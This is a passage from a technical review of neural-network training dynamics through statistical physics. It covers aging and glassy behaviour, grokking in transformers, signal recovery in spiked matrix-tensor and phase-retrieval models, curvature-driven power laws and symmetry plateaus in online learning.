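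There is good evidence for many minima. Every pair of networks trained at $\lambda=0.01$ ended a considerable distance apart. Distance alone proves little, because exchanging two hidden units moves the weights without changing the function, but the final losses also differed, so the networks had found different minima. The state with all weights at zero also remains a local minimum below the transition, because each path through the six hidden layers multiplies seven weights, and so near zero the data term changes far less than the squared penalty. This may be why a few runs just below the transition stayed at high loss for a long time.

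A landscape with many minima does not necessarily produce glassy motion, so Kerr Winter and Janssen measured the dynamics separately. They trained each network with stochastic gradient descent to reach a low region of the landscape quickly. Then they switched to Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature, typically waited 20,000 steps, and recorded the fraction $Q(t)$ of weights that were still within a small distance $\epsilon$ of their values at the start of the measurement. They defined the relaxation time as the time at which one weight in ten has moved further than $\epsilon$. They averaged over about 50 starting points for each setting.

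At high temperature, the relaxation time was proportional to $1/T$ in every type of network. Free random walks behave this way because noise moves a weight a distance of order $\sqrt{Tt}$ in time $t$, so the time to move a distance $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^2/T$. In a glass, the relaxation time would grow faster than $1/T$ as the temperature fell and diverge at a positive temperature. This did not happen in any of the networks. In networks below the interpolation transition, and in those with a penalty, the relaxation time became independent of $T$ at low temperature. In large networks without a penalty, it remained proportional to $1/T$.

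This result helps distinguish barrier crossing from slow descent. Below the temperature at which the curve levels off, the networks moved as fast as they did at zero temperature, where they can only go downhill. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the networks are trapped in basins. If so, the measured motion is slow descent towards the bottom of a basin, with no visible contribution from escapes over barriers.

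The displacement curves showed no plateau from trapping. A small flat stretch appeared at low temperature, but it also appeared at zero temperature, so it reflects the path of the descent. Networks probably differ from ordinary glasses because a particle in a glass sits in a cage about as wide as itself, whereas the basins of a network have no typical size and may be long in some directions and narrow in others.

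Aging occurred at low temperature in the small networks and in those with a penalty. The waiting time made no difference at high temperature, or at any temperature in large networks without a penalty. The longest waiting time was only 7.5 times the shortest, which is too narrow a range to determine a law for the aging.

Some other similarities to glasses are harder to interpret. At low temperature the weights split into a mobile group and a nearly immobile one, as the particles of a glass do. This happened in every type of network trained on the digit images, but not in large networks trained on CIFAR-10. $Q(t)$ also fell as $t^{-0.48}$, close to the exponent of −0.5 in a simplified theory of glass-forming liquids. But the chance that a one-dimensional random walk is still near its start also falls as $t^{-0.5}$, so this agreement is weak evidence for glassiness.

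### Why the studies disagree about large networks

| | *Comparing Dynamics* | Hertz and Tyrcha | Kerr Winter and Janssen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of measurement | Throughout training | Throughout training | After a first round of training |
| Noise | Random batches | Random batches | Uniform Langevin noise |
| Small networks | Age | Age | Age at low temperature |
| Large networks | Age until the loss nears zero | Age until the loss nears its lowest value | Do not age |

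The conflict in the last row mostly comes from timing. The first two studies followed the weights while the loss was still falling. Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring after stochastic gradient descent had brought the large networks to zero loss. At that stage, the first two studies also found that aging ends. No experiment has found both aging and its absence in the same kind of network at the same stage of training.

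The choice of loss increases the contrast. Where the quadratic hinge loss is zero, its slope is also zero, so only the Langevin noise moves the weights, and they diffuse freely. At zero temperature the weights barely move, and the large networks had a mean-square displacement of around $10^{-16}$ after 100,000 steps. The cross-entropy loss used for the chorale networks always has some slope, so their weights keep drifting.

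The noise also differs. Langevin noise keeps moving the weights where the loss is flat, whereas batch noise can fade as the fit improves. Following one large network from its random start, once with each kind of noise, would separate the effect of noise from that of timing. Kerr Winter and Janssen would have preferred to use Langevin dynamics from the beginning, but it was too slow.

Their finding that relaxation times do not diverge also depends on how they defined relaxation. The usual overlap decayed too slowly to be practical, so they counted a weight as having moved when it had changed by a small fraction of the typical spread of the weights. This fraction was 1/300 in networks with a penalty, 1/500 in small networks and 1/6,000 in large ones. Varying it fifty-fold shifted the curves without altering their shape. Still, these motions are small, whereas the plateau in the p-spin model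 at $T=0.5$ comes only when the mean-square displacement has reached about a third of its final value. The test would not detect a network that relaxes quickly on the small scale but remains stuck on the large one.

All three studies are limited in size and repetition. The chorale results mostly come from single runs, because each run took between 40 and 150 hours on a laptop. A second start at width 30 did give the same decay exponent. Baity-Jesi and colleagues averaged over eight starting points for the fully connected network and two for the residual network, and used one for each of the others. They did not train the residual network, which is by far the closest to what engineers use, long enough to show a clean end to aging. In deeper residual networks, the weights diffused at the expected rate, but the curves for different waiting times did not collapse well onto one another. The evidence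 that large networks stop aging is therefore strongest for the smaller of those large networks.

None of the studies enlarged the network and the training set together while keeping their ratio fixed. Physicists do this to tell whether times grow with the size of the system. Without that test, calling the behavior a "phase" is an extrapolation.

### Aging without a rough landscape

An independent replication has better statistics. Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022), in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, averaged over 50 to 100 runs per measurement and studied only networks too small to fit their data. They asked how long a network of age $t_w$ takes to move a fixed distance, and fitted this time $t^*$ to

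$$t^*\propto t_w^{\,\mu}.$$

Herrera Segura and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 7 to 17 units each on handwritten digits and found $\mu=0.709\pm0.017$ regardless of width. A network ten times as old takes about five times as long to move the same distance. Physicists call this subaging because the slowdown is less than proportional to age. The result conflicts with the collapse on $\tau/\tau_w$ in the chorale networks, which corresponds to $\mu=1$, but the two values are not directly comparable because Herrera Segura and colleagues did not correct for changes in the noise.

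Their most informative experiment used a problem small enough that other researchers had already mapped its loss landscape. Networks with about 70 weights had to predict which of four stable shapes a cluster of three atoms would settle into. With 1,000 training examples, earlier searches had found around 10 local minima for one hidden layer, 1,000 for two and 10,000 for three. All three networks aged, and at long waiting times they did so with the same exponent. If aging came from moving among minima, it should have differed greatly among them.

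Herrera Segura and colleagues then reduced the network to a chain of three hidden layers with one neuron each. A day-long search of its landscape found only one pair of minima, although it may have missed others. The chain aged much as the larger networks did.

Aging is a robust finding in networks that cannot fit their data, since it appears with images, chords and atoms, and in both feedforward and recurrent networks. But aging does not establish that the landscape is full of minima, because a ferromagnet also relaxes slowly and has only two lowest states. The displacement curves of the 10-unit and 30-unit networks look like those of a spin glass, but other slow processes could produce similar curves.

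Averaging over all the weights may also hide differences within a network. *Comparing Dynamics* and the later studies mostly report one curve per network. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) instead measured correlations in each layer of a model network at a fixed temperature. It found aging in the network as a whole, but some layers moved freely while others hardly moved. A single curve would average these layers together.

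### Evidence from transformers

None of these experiments used a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The closest test concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but begins to answer new ones correctly only much later. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that the early fitting resembles the rapid cooling of a liquid into a glass, and the later improvement resembles the glass's slow relaxation.

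They trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, for example $x^2+y$ modulo 67, and estimated the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The states that answer new examples correctly occupied far more volume than those that had only memorised the training set, and no low-volume bottleneck lay between them. If this is right, such a bottleneck does not cause the delay. However, the estimates use only two coordinates, so a path that looks open in them could still be blocked in the full weight space.

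In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of the same kind of transformer through 20 runs of 10,000 passes through the data. They trained a network up to a waiting time, copied it, and continued training each copy with its own very weak random noise. Every step used the full training set, so without the noise the copies would have stayed identical. Copies made at the start drifted apart, kept a constant similarity during the memorisation stage, and separated further around the time the network began to generalise. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 passes remained almost identical for most of the run.

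Chan and colleagues interpret this dependence on the waiting time as aging. It does show that older networks are more stable against small disturbances. But two copies that descend into the same smooth valley also stay together, because the slopes on either side push them back towards its floor. Each copy's path became nearly straight during memorisation, which is at least as consistent with slow descent along a valley as with confinement in a glass. A more direct test of aging would compare a network with its own earlier state and correct for the noise, as both Baity-Jesi and colleagues and Hertz and Tyrcha did.

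They also tried to speed up training with a trick from simulations of glass-forming liquids, where swapping the identities of particles helps the liquid reach equilibrium. Whenever the path became too straight, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer. The network then generalised after about 650 passes, compared with about 3,000 for a standard optimiser without swaps. Strong random noise also shortened the delay. These interventions show that the original route was slower than necessary, but they would also help a network that was moving slowly down a gentle slope. Training accuracy was already above 99 percent when the delay began, so grokking is a delay in generalisation, not a failure to fit the training data.

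The evidence for full-sized language models is less direct. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that their loss typically starts to fall more slowly at an abrupt point early in training. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve consists of nearly straight pieces with a bend between them. In larger models, the bend comes at a lower loss or the slope after it is steeper, so the slowdown affects them less, as it does near the interpolation transition. However, we cannot tell from a loss curve whether the weights age.

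*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) examined the weights of Olmo-3, a language model with about seven billion of them, during its initial training. Over long stretches, the weight vector moved by more than a third of its length, but this affected the model's predictions about as much as a random displacement of the same size would have, with ratios of 0.78 and 0.95 in two such stretches. Random batches could produce such motion by pushing the weights in directions that matter little, which would resemble the diffusion that Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw at the bottom of the landscape. These ratios are not enough to test for aging, which would require displacement curves from several waiting times in the same run.

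## Can gradient descent find the right answer while bad minima remain?

The p-spin model's couplings are pure noise, so none of its minima is the right answer. Training data, however, usually contain a pattern. To study this case, physicists hide an answer, called the signal, in a random problem and ask when gradient descent from a random start finds it. Between 2018 and 2020, Stefano Sarao Mannelli, Giulio Biroli, Florent Krzakala, Lenka Zdeborová and colleagues analyzed one such model in detail. They found that gradient descent reaches the signal under a wide range of conditions, even though exponentially many bad minima remain.

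### A signal hidden in a glass

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2018), in *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference*, studied the spiked matrix-tensor model. The signal is a vector $x^*$ of $N$ numbers whose squares add up to $N$. A student who wants to recover it receives two noisy records, one of products of pairs and one of products of triples:

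$$Y_{ij}=\frac{x^*_ix^*_j}{\sqrt N}+\xi_{ij},\qquad T_{ijk}=\frac{\sqrt2}{N}\,x^*_ix^*_jx^*_k+\xi_{ijk}.$$

The noise in the matrix $Y$ has variance $\Delta_2$ and the noise in the tensor $T$ has variance $\Delta_3$. If $m$ is the overlap between a guess $x$ and the signal, the loss of the guess is, apart from constants,

$$\mathcal L(x)=-\frac{1}{\Delta_2\sqrt N}\sum_{i<j}\xi_{ij}x_ix_j-\frac{\sqrt2}{\Delta_3N}\sum_{i<j<k}\xi_{ijk}x_ix_jx_k-N\left(\frac{m^2}{2\Delta_2}+\frac{m^3}{3\Delta_3}\right).$$

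The two sums are the energy of a mixed spin glass, and the last term pulls the guess towards the signal. A random start has an overlap $m$ with the signal of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.01 for 10,000 unknowns. At this overlap, $m^3$ is negligible compared with $m^2$, so only the matrix guides the first steps, and the tensor adds little besides roughness.

### When a signal shows in a random matrix

Whether descent notices the pull depends on a result about random matrices, the BBP transition, named after a 2005 paper by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Take a large symmetric random matrix $W$ whose eigenvalues fill a semicircle from −2 to 2, and add a signal of strength $\theta$ along a unit vector $v$. An eigenvector $u$ of the sum, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, satisfies

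$$(W+\theta vv^\top)u=\lambda u .$$

Solving for $u$ gives $u=\theta\,(v\cdot u)\,(\lambda-W)^{-1}v$. Taking the inner product with $v$ and cancelling $v\cdot u$ leaves

$$\frac1\theta=v^\top(\lambda-W)^{-1}v .$$

Since $W$ has no preferred direction, for large $N$ the right side is just the average of $1/(\lambda-s)$ over the eigenvalues $s$ in the semicircle, which is

$$g(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda-\sqrt{\lambda^2-4}}{2}.$$

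Above the semicircle, $g$ falls from 1 at $\lambda=2$ towards 0, so a solution exists only if $\theta>1$. It is

$$\lambda=\theta+\frac1\theta,\qquad (v\cdot u)^2=1-\frac1{\theta^2}.$$

For $\theta=1.25$ the separate eigenvalue is 2.05, just outside the semicircle, yet its eigenvector has an overlap of 0.6 with the signal. For $\theta=0.9$ no eigenvalue lies outside the semicircle, and the leading eigenvector's overlap with the signal is only of order $1/\sqrt N$.

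Bonnaire and colleagues study gradient descent with the matrix alone, without the tensor, where the only minima are two opposite points with the same energy. In a very large system, the energy per spin first approaches −1, with an excess that shrinks as $3/(8t)$. If $\theta>1$, the system leaves this level after a time of order $\ln N$ and falls exponentially fast to $-\tfrac12(\theta+1/\theta)$, which is −1.025 for $\theta=1.25$. If $\theta<1$, the power law continues. A power-law slowdown can therefore occur in a landscape with no bad minima.

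### How the traps turn into saddles

Adding the tensor creates exponentially many bad minima. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, calculated the Hessian at stationary points that have zero overlap with the signal. With $\kappa=\sqrt{1/\Delta_2+2/\Delta_3}$ it has the form

$$\mathcal H=\kappa\left[W+t\,I-\theta\,vv^\top\right],\qquad \theta=\frac{1}{\Delta_2\,\kappa},$$

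where $v$ points towards the signal and $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $t$ shifts the semicircle and is larger at lower energies. At the threshold states, where a quench of a simple glass ends, $t=2$ and the edge of the semicircle touches zero.

The signal now enters with a minus sign, so the separate eigenvalue appears below the semicircle, at $\kappa(t-\theta-1/\theta)$. At the threshold states this equals

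$$-\frac{\kappa(\theta-1)^2}{\theta},$$

which is negative as soon as $\theta$ exceeds 1. The states that would have trapped the descent have become saddles with a single downhill direction, and that direction points partly towards the answer.

When $\Delta_3=1$, the condition $\theta=1$ gives $1/\Delta_2=2$. At $1/\Delta_2=1.9$, $\theta$ is 0.96 and gradient descent stays at the threshold energy. At $1/\Delta_2=2.3$, $\theta$ is 1.11, the separate eigenvalue is about −0.022, and its eigenvector has an overlap of 0.43 with the signal. Numerical solutions of the dynamical equations agree with this. The energy levels off near the threshold in both cases, but at $1/\Delta_2=2.3$ it later drops to that of the global minimum.

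An eigenvalue of −0.022 makes the overlap grow roughly as $e^{0.022t}$. With a million unknowns, the overlap starts near 0.001 and takes about 300 units of time to become appreciable; with a trillion, it takes about 600. By contrast, crossing a barrier whose height grows with $N$ would take exponentially long.

At 2.3, the most numerous minima, those at the threshold energy, have become saddles, but exponentially many deeper minima remain. These have a larger $t$, so their separate eigenvalue is still positive when it emerges. By the formula above, any minimum whose semicircle starts more than 0.022 above zero remains stable. These minima don't stop gradient descent from finding the right answer because, in a very large system, a random start almost never lies in their basins. In a low-dimensional landscape, a random start would have a real chance of landing in one.

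The value $1/\Delta_2=2$ is a conjecture. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also derived it from the dynamics, by assuming that the system's state gradually stops depending on its early history, as in the pure p-spin model. Lang and colleagues later found mixed models in which this dependence persists. The landscape argument requires weaker assumptions, since $\theta$ is the same at every stationary point with zero overlap, so any marginal minimum among them becomes unstable at $\theta=1$, whatever its energy.

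### Why the thresholds differ

Gradient descent is not the best method for this problem. The main alternative, message passing, repeatedly multiplies the current guess by the data and subtracts a correction for the guess's influence on the previous step. One version is designed to minimize the expected error and another to minimize the loss. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) compared the conditions under which the loss-minimizing version and gradient descent succeed with those under which the bad minima disappear.

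The table gives the smallest $1/\Delta_2$ at which each event occurs when $\Delta_3=1$. A larger value means that the method needs a cleaner matrix.

| Event | $1/\Delta_2$ | Condition for any $\Delta_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery becomes possible at all | 1 | Below 1 if $\Delta_3<1$ |
| Message passing for the lowest error succeeds | 1 | $1/\Delta_2=1$ |
| Langevin dynamics at temperature 1 succeeds | 1.41 | $1/\Delta_2=\sqrt{2/\Delta_3}$, but at least 1 |
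| Message passing for the lowest loss succeeds | 1.62 | $1/\Delta_2=\sqrt{1/\Delta_2+1/\Delta_3}$ |
| Gradient descent succeeds | 2 | $1/\Delta_2=\sqrt{1/\Delta_2+2/\Delta_3}$ |
| The bad minima vanish | 2.57 | Found numerically |

The first two thresholds coincide at $\Delta_3=1$ but differ when the tensor is less noisy. At $\Delta_3=0.5$, recovery becomes possible at about 0.85, according to the formula for the best possible error, while message passing still requires a value of 1. Between these values, the most probable guesses have a sizeable overlap with the signal, but improbable guesses lie between them and the region of zero overlap. Researchers expect every efficient algorithm to fail in this range.

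Message passing for the lowest error multiplies a small overlap by $1/\Delta_2$ at each step, so the tensor noise does not affect whether the overlap starts to grow. Gradient descent, however, has to move through the landscape that this noise creates. It also needs a stronger signal than the version of message passing that minimises the loss. The square root in the condition for that version is the typical size of the random slope, while in the condition for gradient descent it is the typical size of the random curvature. The tensor contributes twice as much to the variance of the curvature as to the variance of the slope.

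This also explains an odd finding of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues. They fixed $\Delta_2$ at 0.7 and lowered the tensor's noise, $\Delta_3$, which should make the problem easier. Message passing took about as long as before, but Langevin dynamics took much longer. The loss divides each record by its noise variance, so a cleaner record gets more weight, and its remaining noise makes the landscape rougher. By the condition in the table, Langevin dynamics at temperature 1 fails once $\Delta_3$ falls below 0.98.

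Descent succeeds despite bad minima between 2 and 2.57, the last gap in the table. It can also be slow where there are no bad minima. For $\Delta_3=4$, the bad minima vanish at 1.57, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues extrapolated that the time to find the signal diverges at 1.35, close to the 1.37 that the formula gives. Descent was already much slower just above 1.57 because of critical slowing down on the approach to the threshold, which counting minima would not have revealed.

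### Phase retrieval

The matrix-tensor model has no training examples. Phase retrieval does, and one can read it as a small network learning from a teacher. The teacher has a hidden weight vector $W^*$ and answers each random input $x_\mu$ with the square of $y_\mu=x_\mu\cdot W^*$, which conceals the sign. The student tries to match the answers with its own weights $W$ and outputs $\hat y_\mu=x_\mu\cdot W$. In imaging, the same problem arises when a detector records the intensity of light but not its phase. The loss is

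$$\mathcal L=\frac12\sum_{\mu=1}^{\alpha N}\left(\hat y_\mu^2-y_\mu^2\right)^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per weight.

Below $\alpha=0.5$, no method does better than guessing. Exact recovery becomes possible at $\alpha=1$, and message passing achieves it above 1.13. Known proofs that the bad minima disappear require a number of examples proportional to $N\log^3N$. For 16,384 weights, this would be about 900 examples per weight if the unknown constant of proportionality were 1.

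In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) asked where gradient descent falls between these extremes. They first shuffled the answers, which removes the signal, and used the loss at which descent stopped as the threshold energy. With the true answers and 16,384 weights, runs at $\alpha=6$ stayed at high loss, while runs at 18 and 24 quickly reached zero. At 12, runs stayed near the threshold energy for a long time, after which some succeeded and others did not.

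They also tracked the Hessian of a network with 2,048 weights at $\alpha=10$. As the loss crossed the threshold energy, after about 1,210 steps, the smallest eigenvalue separated from the rest. The student then moved towards the teacher. In runs at other values of $\alpha$, the corresponding eigenvector began to overlap with the teacher's weights at the same $\alpha$ where the eigenvalue separated. The mechanism of the matrix-tensor model therefore also works with training examples and a loss that is not a Gaussian random function.

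The predicted threshold is less certain. An approximate replica calculation put it at $\alpha=13.8$, but a large share of simulated runs succeeded at $\alpha$ below about 7. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues could not explain the difference or say whether it would persist in larger systems.

### Curvature that points to the signal and then loses it

Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) offered a likely explanation in *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization*. They followed the Hessian in phase retrieval from the first step rather than only at the threshold. With enough examples, the Hessian at the random start has a downhill direction towards the signal. This direction can disappear during the descent, in which case the system ends up among marginal bad minima.

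One can see the early direction in the formula for the loss. On the sphere, the Hessian is

$$\mathcal H=\sum_\mu\left(6\hat y_\mu^2-2y_\mu^2\right)x_\mu x_\mu^\top-\mu_0 I ,$$

where $\mu_0$ comes from the fixed length of $W$. At a random start $\hat y$ and $y$ are independent Gaussian numbers with unit variance, and $\mu_0=4\alpha$. Averaging over the inputs gives a curvature of zero in every direction unrelated to the signal and $-4\alpha$ along the signal. With a limited number of examples, fluctuations spread the zeros into a broad band, and the signal shows only if $\alpha$ is large enough for its eigenvalue to leave the band.

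As the student fits the examples, $\hat y^2$ and $y^2$ become correlated, even while the two weight vectors remain unrelated. The first term then adds more curvature along the signal, because its contribution there includes the average of $6\hat y^2y^2$. This argument is rough because the weights now depend on the inputs, but it suggests why fitting the data can erase the early direction.

If the early direction lasts only a finite time, it can be decisive in a finite system but is useless with infinitely many weights, because the overlap then starts at zero and cannot grow to a visible size. If the overlap grows fiftyfold before the direction disappears, it would go from about 0.03 to order one with 1,000 weights, but only from about 0.0001 to 0.005 with 100 million. The overlap must grow by a factor of order $\sqrt N$, which takes a time proportional to $\ln N$ when growth is exponential,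 so the effect of size fades very slowly. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota found that finite systems recover the signal with far fewer examples than the infinite-size theory requires. Thresholds for infinite systems can therefore overestimate how many examples are needed for any network that fits on a computer.

### Noise that helps

Langevin dynamics, which adds thermal noise to gradient descent, succeeds from 1.41 upwards at temperature 1, whereas noiseless gradient descent on the same loss needs 2. *Thresholds of descending algorithms in inference problems* (Sarao Mannelli and Zdeborová, 2020) gives a formula for any temperature $T$, in which the tensor's contribution $2/\Delta_3$ is multiplied by $1-T\Delta_2$. A plausible explanation is that thermal motion spreads the system over many nearby guesses, which averages out part of the tensor's roughness but leaves the matrix's pull unchanged.

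The noise of stochastic gradient descent is harder to analyse because it depends on the data and the current weights. In *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021) compared several algorithms on phase retrieval. In simulations, the stochastic versions recovered the signal where full gradient descent failed. They also derived dynamical mean-field equations for the entire trajectories of a version of stochastic descent in which each example stays in the batch for a while. This gives the algorithm a well-defined continuous-time limit. The equations assume a start that already overlaps somewhat with the signal, so they do not cover the escape from a purely random start.

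In 2023 Kamali and Urbani used dynamical mean-field theory to compare the two algorithms on another problem with a glassy landscape, in which the student must recover a signal from nonlinear measurements. Stochastic descent with small batches clearly outperformed full descent. They fitted a power law to the recovery times and estimated that stochastic descent also succeeds with a weaker signal. This estimate depends on extrapolating the fit, as do the estimates of the critical width in the chorale networks.

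### Noise that hurts, and the cost of fresh examples

Noise can also keep descent away from the signal. Bonnaire and colleagues illustrate this with a tensor problem in which every step uses a fresh, independently drawn tensor. No fixed glassy landscape exists, since the noise changes all the time. If the interactions involve $p$ spins, the signal has strength $r$ and the noise has strength $T$, the overlap follows

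$$\frac{dm}{dt}\approx r\,m^{p-1}(1-m^2)-T\,m .$$

The second term arises because random kicks push the guess back towards zero overlap, where almost all of the sphere's area lies. For $p=4$, $r=1$ and $T=0.2$, the signal is stronger than this push only when $m$ exceeds about 0.53. With 10,000 unknowns, a random start has an overlap near 0.01, and reaching 0.53 by chance would take exponentially long. Physicists call this an entropic barrier because it comes from the number of uninformative guesses, not their energy.

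Smaller steps weaken the noise but use up more examples. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2021), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how many examples gradient descent needs from a random start when it uses each example once. That number depends mainly on the information exponent $k$, the lowest nonzero power of the overlap $m$ in the average loss. In phase retrieval the average loss is proportional to $1-m^2$, so $k=2$.

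A rough calculation gives the same scaling. With step size $\delta$, each example raises the overlap by about $\delta m^{k-1}/N$ through the signal and lowers it by about $\delta^2m/N$ through the noise. For $k\ge3$ the signal wins only if $\delta$ is below $m^{k-2}$, which is $N^{-(k-2)/2}$ at the start. Even with the largest such step, escape takes about

$$\frac{N}{\delta\,m^{k-2}}\approx N^{k-1}$$

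examples. For $k=2$ the overlap grows exponentially and the number is about $N\log N$, and for $k=1$ it is about $N$. With 1,000 weights these estimates are roughly 1,000 examples for $k=1$, 7,000 for $k=2$, a million for $k=3$ and a billion for $k=4$, leaving aside constants and further logarithms. For $k\ge2$ the average slope vanishes at zero overlap, so the start is a plateau caused by symmetry, whether or not bad minima exist.

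Many practical tasks probably have $k=1$. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues note that even a linear fit beats guessing in most learning problems, and they restrict their theory to problems where it does not. On most tasks, gradient descent would then gain some overlap quickly, without an eigenvalue having to separate first.

However, some overlap with the right answer does not always lead gradient descent to the best minimum. In the matrix-tensor model, descent reaches that minimum once it leaves the threshold states. But a student network with many hidden units can align most of them with the teacher and still stop at one of the bad minima that Huang and colleagues classified. They showed that stochastic gradient descent can also converge to these minima when it uses each example only once, so an unlimited supply of fresh examples does not remove them.

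## Slow learning without a glass: plateaus and uneven curvature

After a quench, the energy of the pure p-spin model decays as a power law, and the model takes longer to move a given distance as it ages. Several simpler systems behave the same way without disorder, or with only one minimum. If training slows down for the same reasons as in one of these systems, it can be very slow even on a landscape with no traps.

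### Uneven curvature

A convex loss has no bad minima, so only its curvature can slow the descent. Take a single linear neuron with $N$ weights that learns from $p$ examples by minimising the squared error. Its loss is exactly quadratic, and its Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs,

$$H_{ij}=\frac1p\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}x_i^\mu x_j^\mu .$$

Gradient descent shrinks the distance to the minimum independently along each eigenvector of $H$. With step size $\eta$ and eigenvalue $\lambda$, the distance is multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, so it takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to shrink substantially. The steepest direction limits the step size, because the iterates overshoot and diverge if $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$. With $\eta=1/\lambda_{\max}$, the flattest direction needs about $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ steps, which determines how long learning takes.

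Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, calculated learning times from the spectrum of such matrices. For independent random inputs with zero mean and $\alpha=p/N$ examples per weight, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}=\left(\frac{1+\sqrt\alpha}{1-\sqrt\alpha}\right)^2 .$$

This gives 9 steps at $\alpha=4$, 98 at $\alpha=1.5$ and about 1,760 at $\alpha=1.1$. The time diverges at $\alpha=1$, where the neuron has just enough weights to fit arbitrary answers. A companion paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, reports the predicted peak for a trained neuron with 100 inputs. So a learning time can diverge at the interpolation transition even when the loss is convex. The slowest time here grows as the inverse square of the distance from the transition, whereas Hertz and Tyrcha's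 chorale networks followed an inverse first power.

The inputs also affect how uneven the curvature is. If the $N$ inputs have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and there are many examples, one eigenvalue is $Nm^2+v$ and all the others are $v$. For 1,000 inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is 1,001. Recoding the inputs as −1 and +1 reduces it to 1. Le Cun and colleagues used this to explain why networks learn faster when their units have outputs centred on zero.

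A power law needs only a wide spread of curvatures. Number the eigenvectors $k=1,2,3,\dots$, and suppose that direction $k$ has curvature $k^{-3/2}$ and contributes $k^{-2}$ to the initial loss. With very small steps, the loss at time $t$ is

$$\mathcal L(t)=\sum_k k^{-2}\,e^{-2k^{-3/2}t}\approx 0.57\,t^{-2/3}.$$

By time $t$, the directions up to about $k=t^{2/3}$ have relaxed, and the rest contribute roughly $1/k$ to the loss. Each direction decays exponentially, but the sum follows a power law with the same exponent as the p-spin model. With a million directions, the smallest curvature is $10^{-9}$ and the power law lasts until $t$ is about a billion. More generally, curvatures $k^{-a}$ and initial losses $k^{-b}$ give the exponent $(b-1)/a$. Since a bowl with a single minimum can produce almost any exponent, a power-law loss curve is not evidence of a glass.

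### Plateaus from symmetry

The loss of a network with hidden units can also stop falling for a long time and then drop. Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* analyzes this behavior in a model that has no quenched disorder because the student trains on a new random example at every step.

The student has $K$ hidden units with weight vectors $J_i$, and its output is the sum of $g(x_i)$, where $x_i=J_i\cdot\xi$ for an input $\xi$ with $N$ components and $g$ is a smooth S-shaped function. The teacher has the same form, with $M$ hidden units, fixed weight vectors $B_n$ and activations $y_n=B_n\cdot\xi$. After each example, the student adds $(\eta/N)\,\delta_i\,\xi$ to $J_i$, where

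$$\delta_i=g'(x_i)\Bigl[\sum_{n}g(y_n)-\sum_{j}g(x_j)\Bigr]$$

is the output error multiplied by the slope of unit $i$. The average error depends only on the overlaps $R_{in}=J_i\cdot B_n$ between student and teacher and $Q_{ik}=J_i\cdot J_k$ within the student. If $t$ is the number of examples divided by $N$, then for large $N$

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{dt}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i y_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{dt}=\eta\,\langle\delta_i x_k+\delta_k x_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle .$$

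The brackets denote averages over inputs. In the first equation, student unit $i$ turns towards teacher unit $n$ when the student unit's error signal correlates with the teacher unit's activation. The term in $\eta^2$ comes from the noise of learning from single examples. Saad and Solla evaluated the averages exactly, which reduces the training of a network with any number of inputs to a few ordinary differential equations.

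When the student and teacher each have three units, the student quickly learns what the teacher's units have in common. Every student unit then has the same overlap of about 0.26 with every teacher unit. For small $\eta$ the error stays at 0.0203, which is 96 percent below the 0.5 of a network that always outputs zero. To remove the remaining error, each student unit must specialise in a different teacher unit. Identical units receive identical updates and stay identical, so specialisation depends on the small differences left over from the random start.

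The symmetric state is a saddle, and these differences grow as $e^{\eta t/\tau}$, with

$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

This is about 21.7 for $K=3$ and approaches $2\pi K$ for many units. A difference of initial size $r_0$ needs a time of about $(\tau/\eta)\ln(1/r_0)$ to become appreciable. Random weight vectors in $N$ dimensions have overlaps of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the plateau lasts for about

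$$t\approx\frac{\tau}{2\eta}\ln N .$$

For $K=3$ and $\eta=0.1$ this gives 500 with 100 inputs and 1,000 with 10,000 inputs. Since $t$ counts examples in units of $N$, the student needs roughly 50,000 examples in the first case and 10 million in the second. The number of examples grows only as $N\ln N$, whereas with barriers it grows exponentially. Saad and Solla's example has an unusually long plateau because they started with overlaps below $10^{-12}$, which would be typical only of a network with $10^{24}$ inputs.

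Larger steps shorten the plateau in proportion to $1/\eta$, but if $\eta$ is too large, the student can no longer converge to the teacher. For three units, an approximate formula gives a limit near $\eta=1.8$. Better learning rules help more. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* derived rules that amplify the differences between units and greatly reduce the plateaus.

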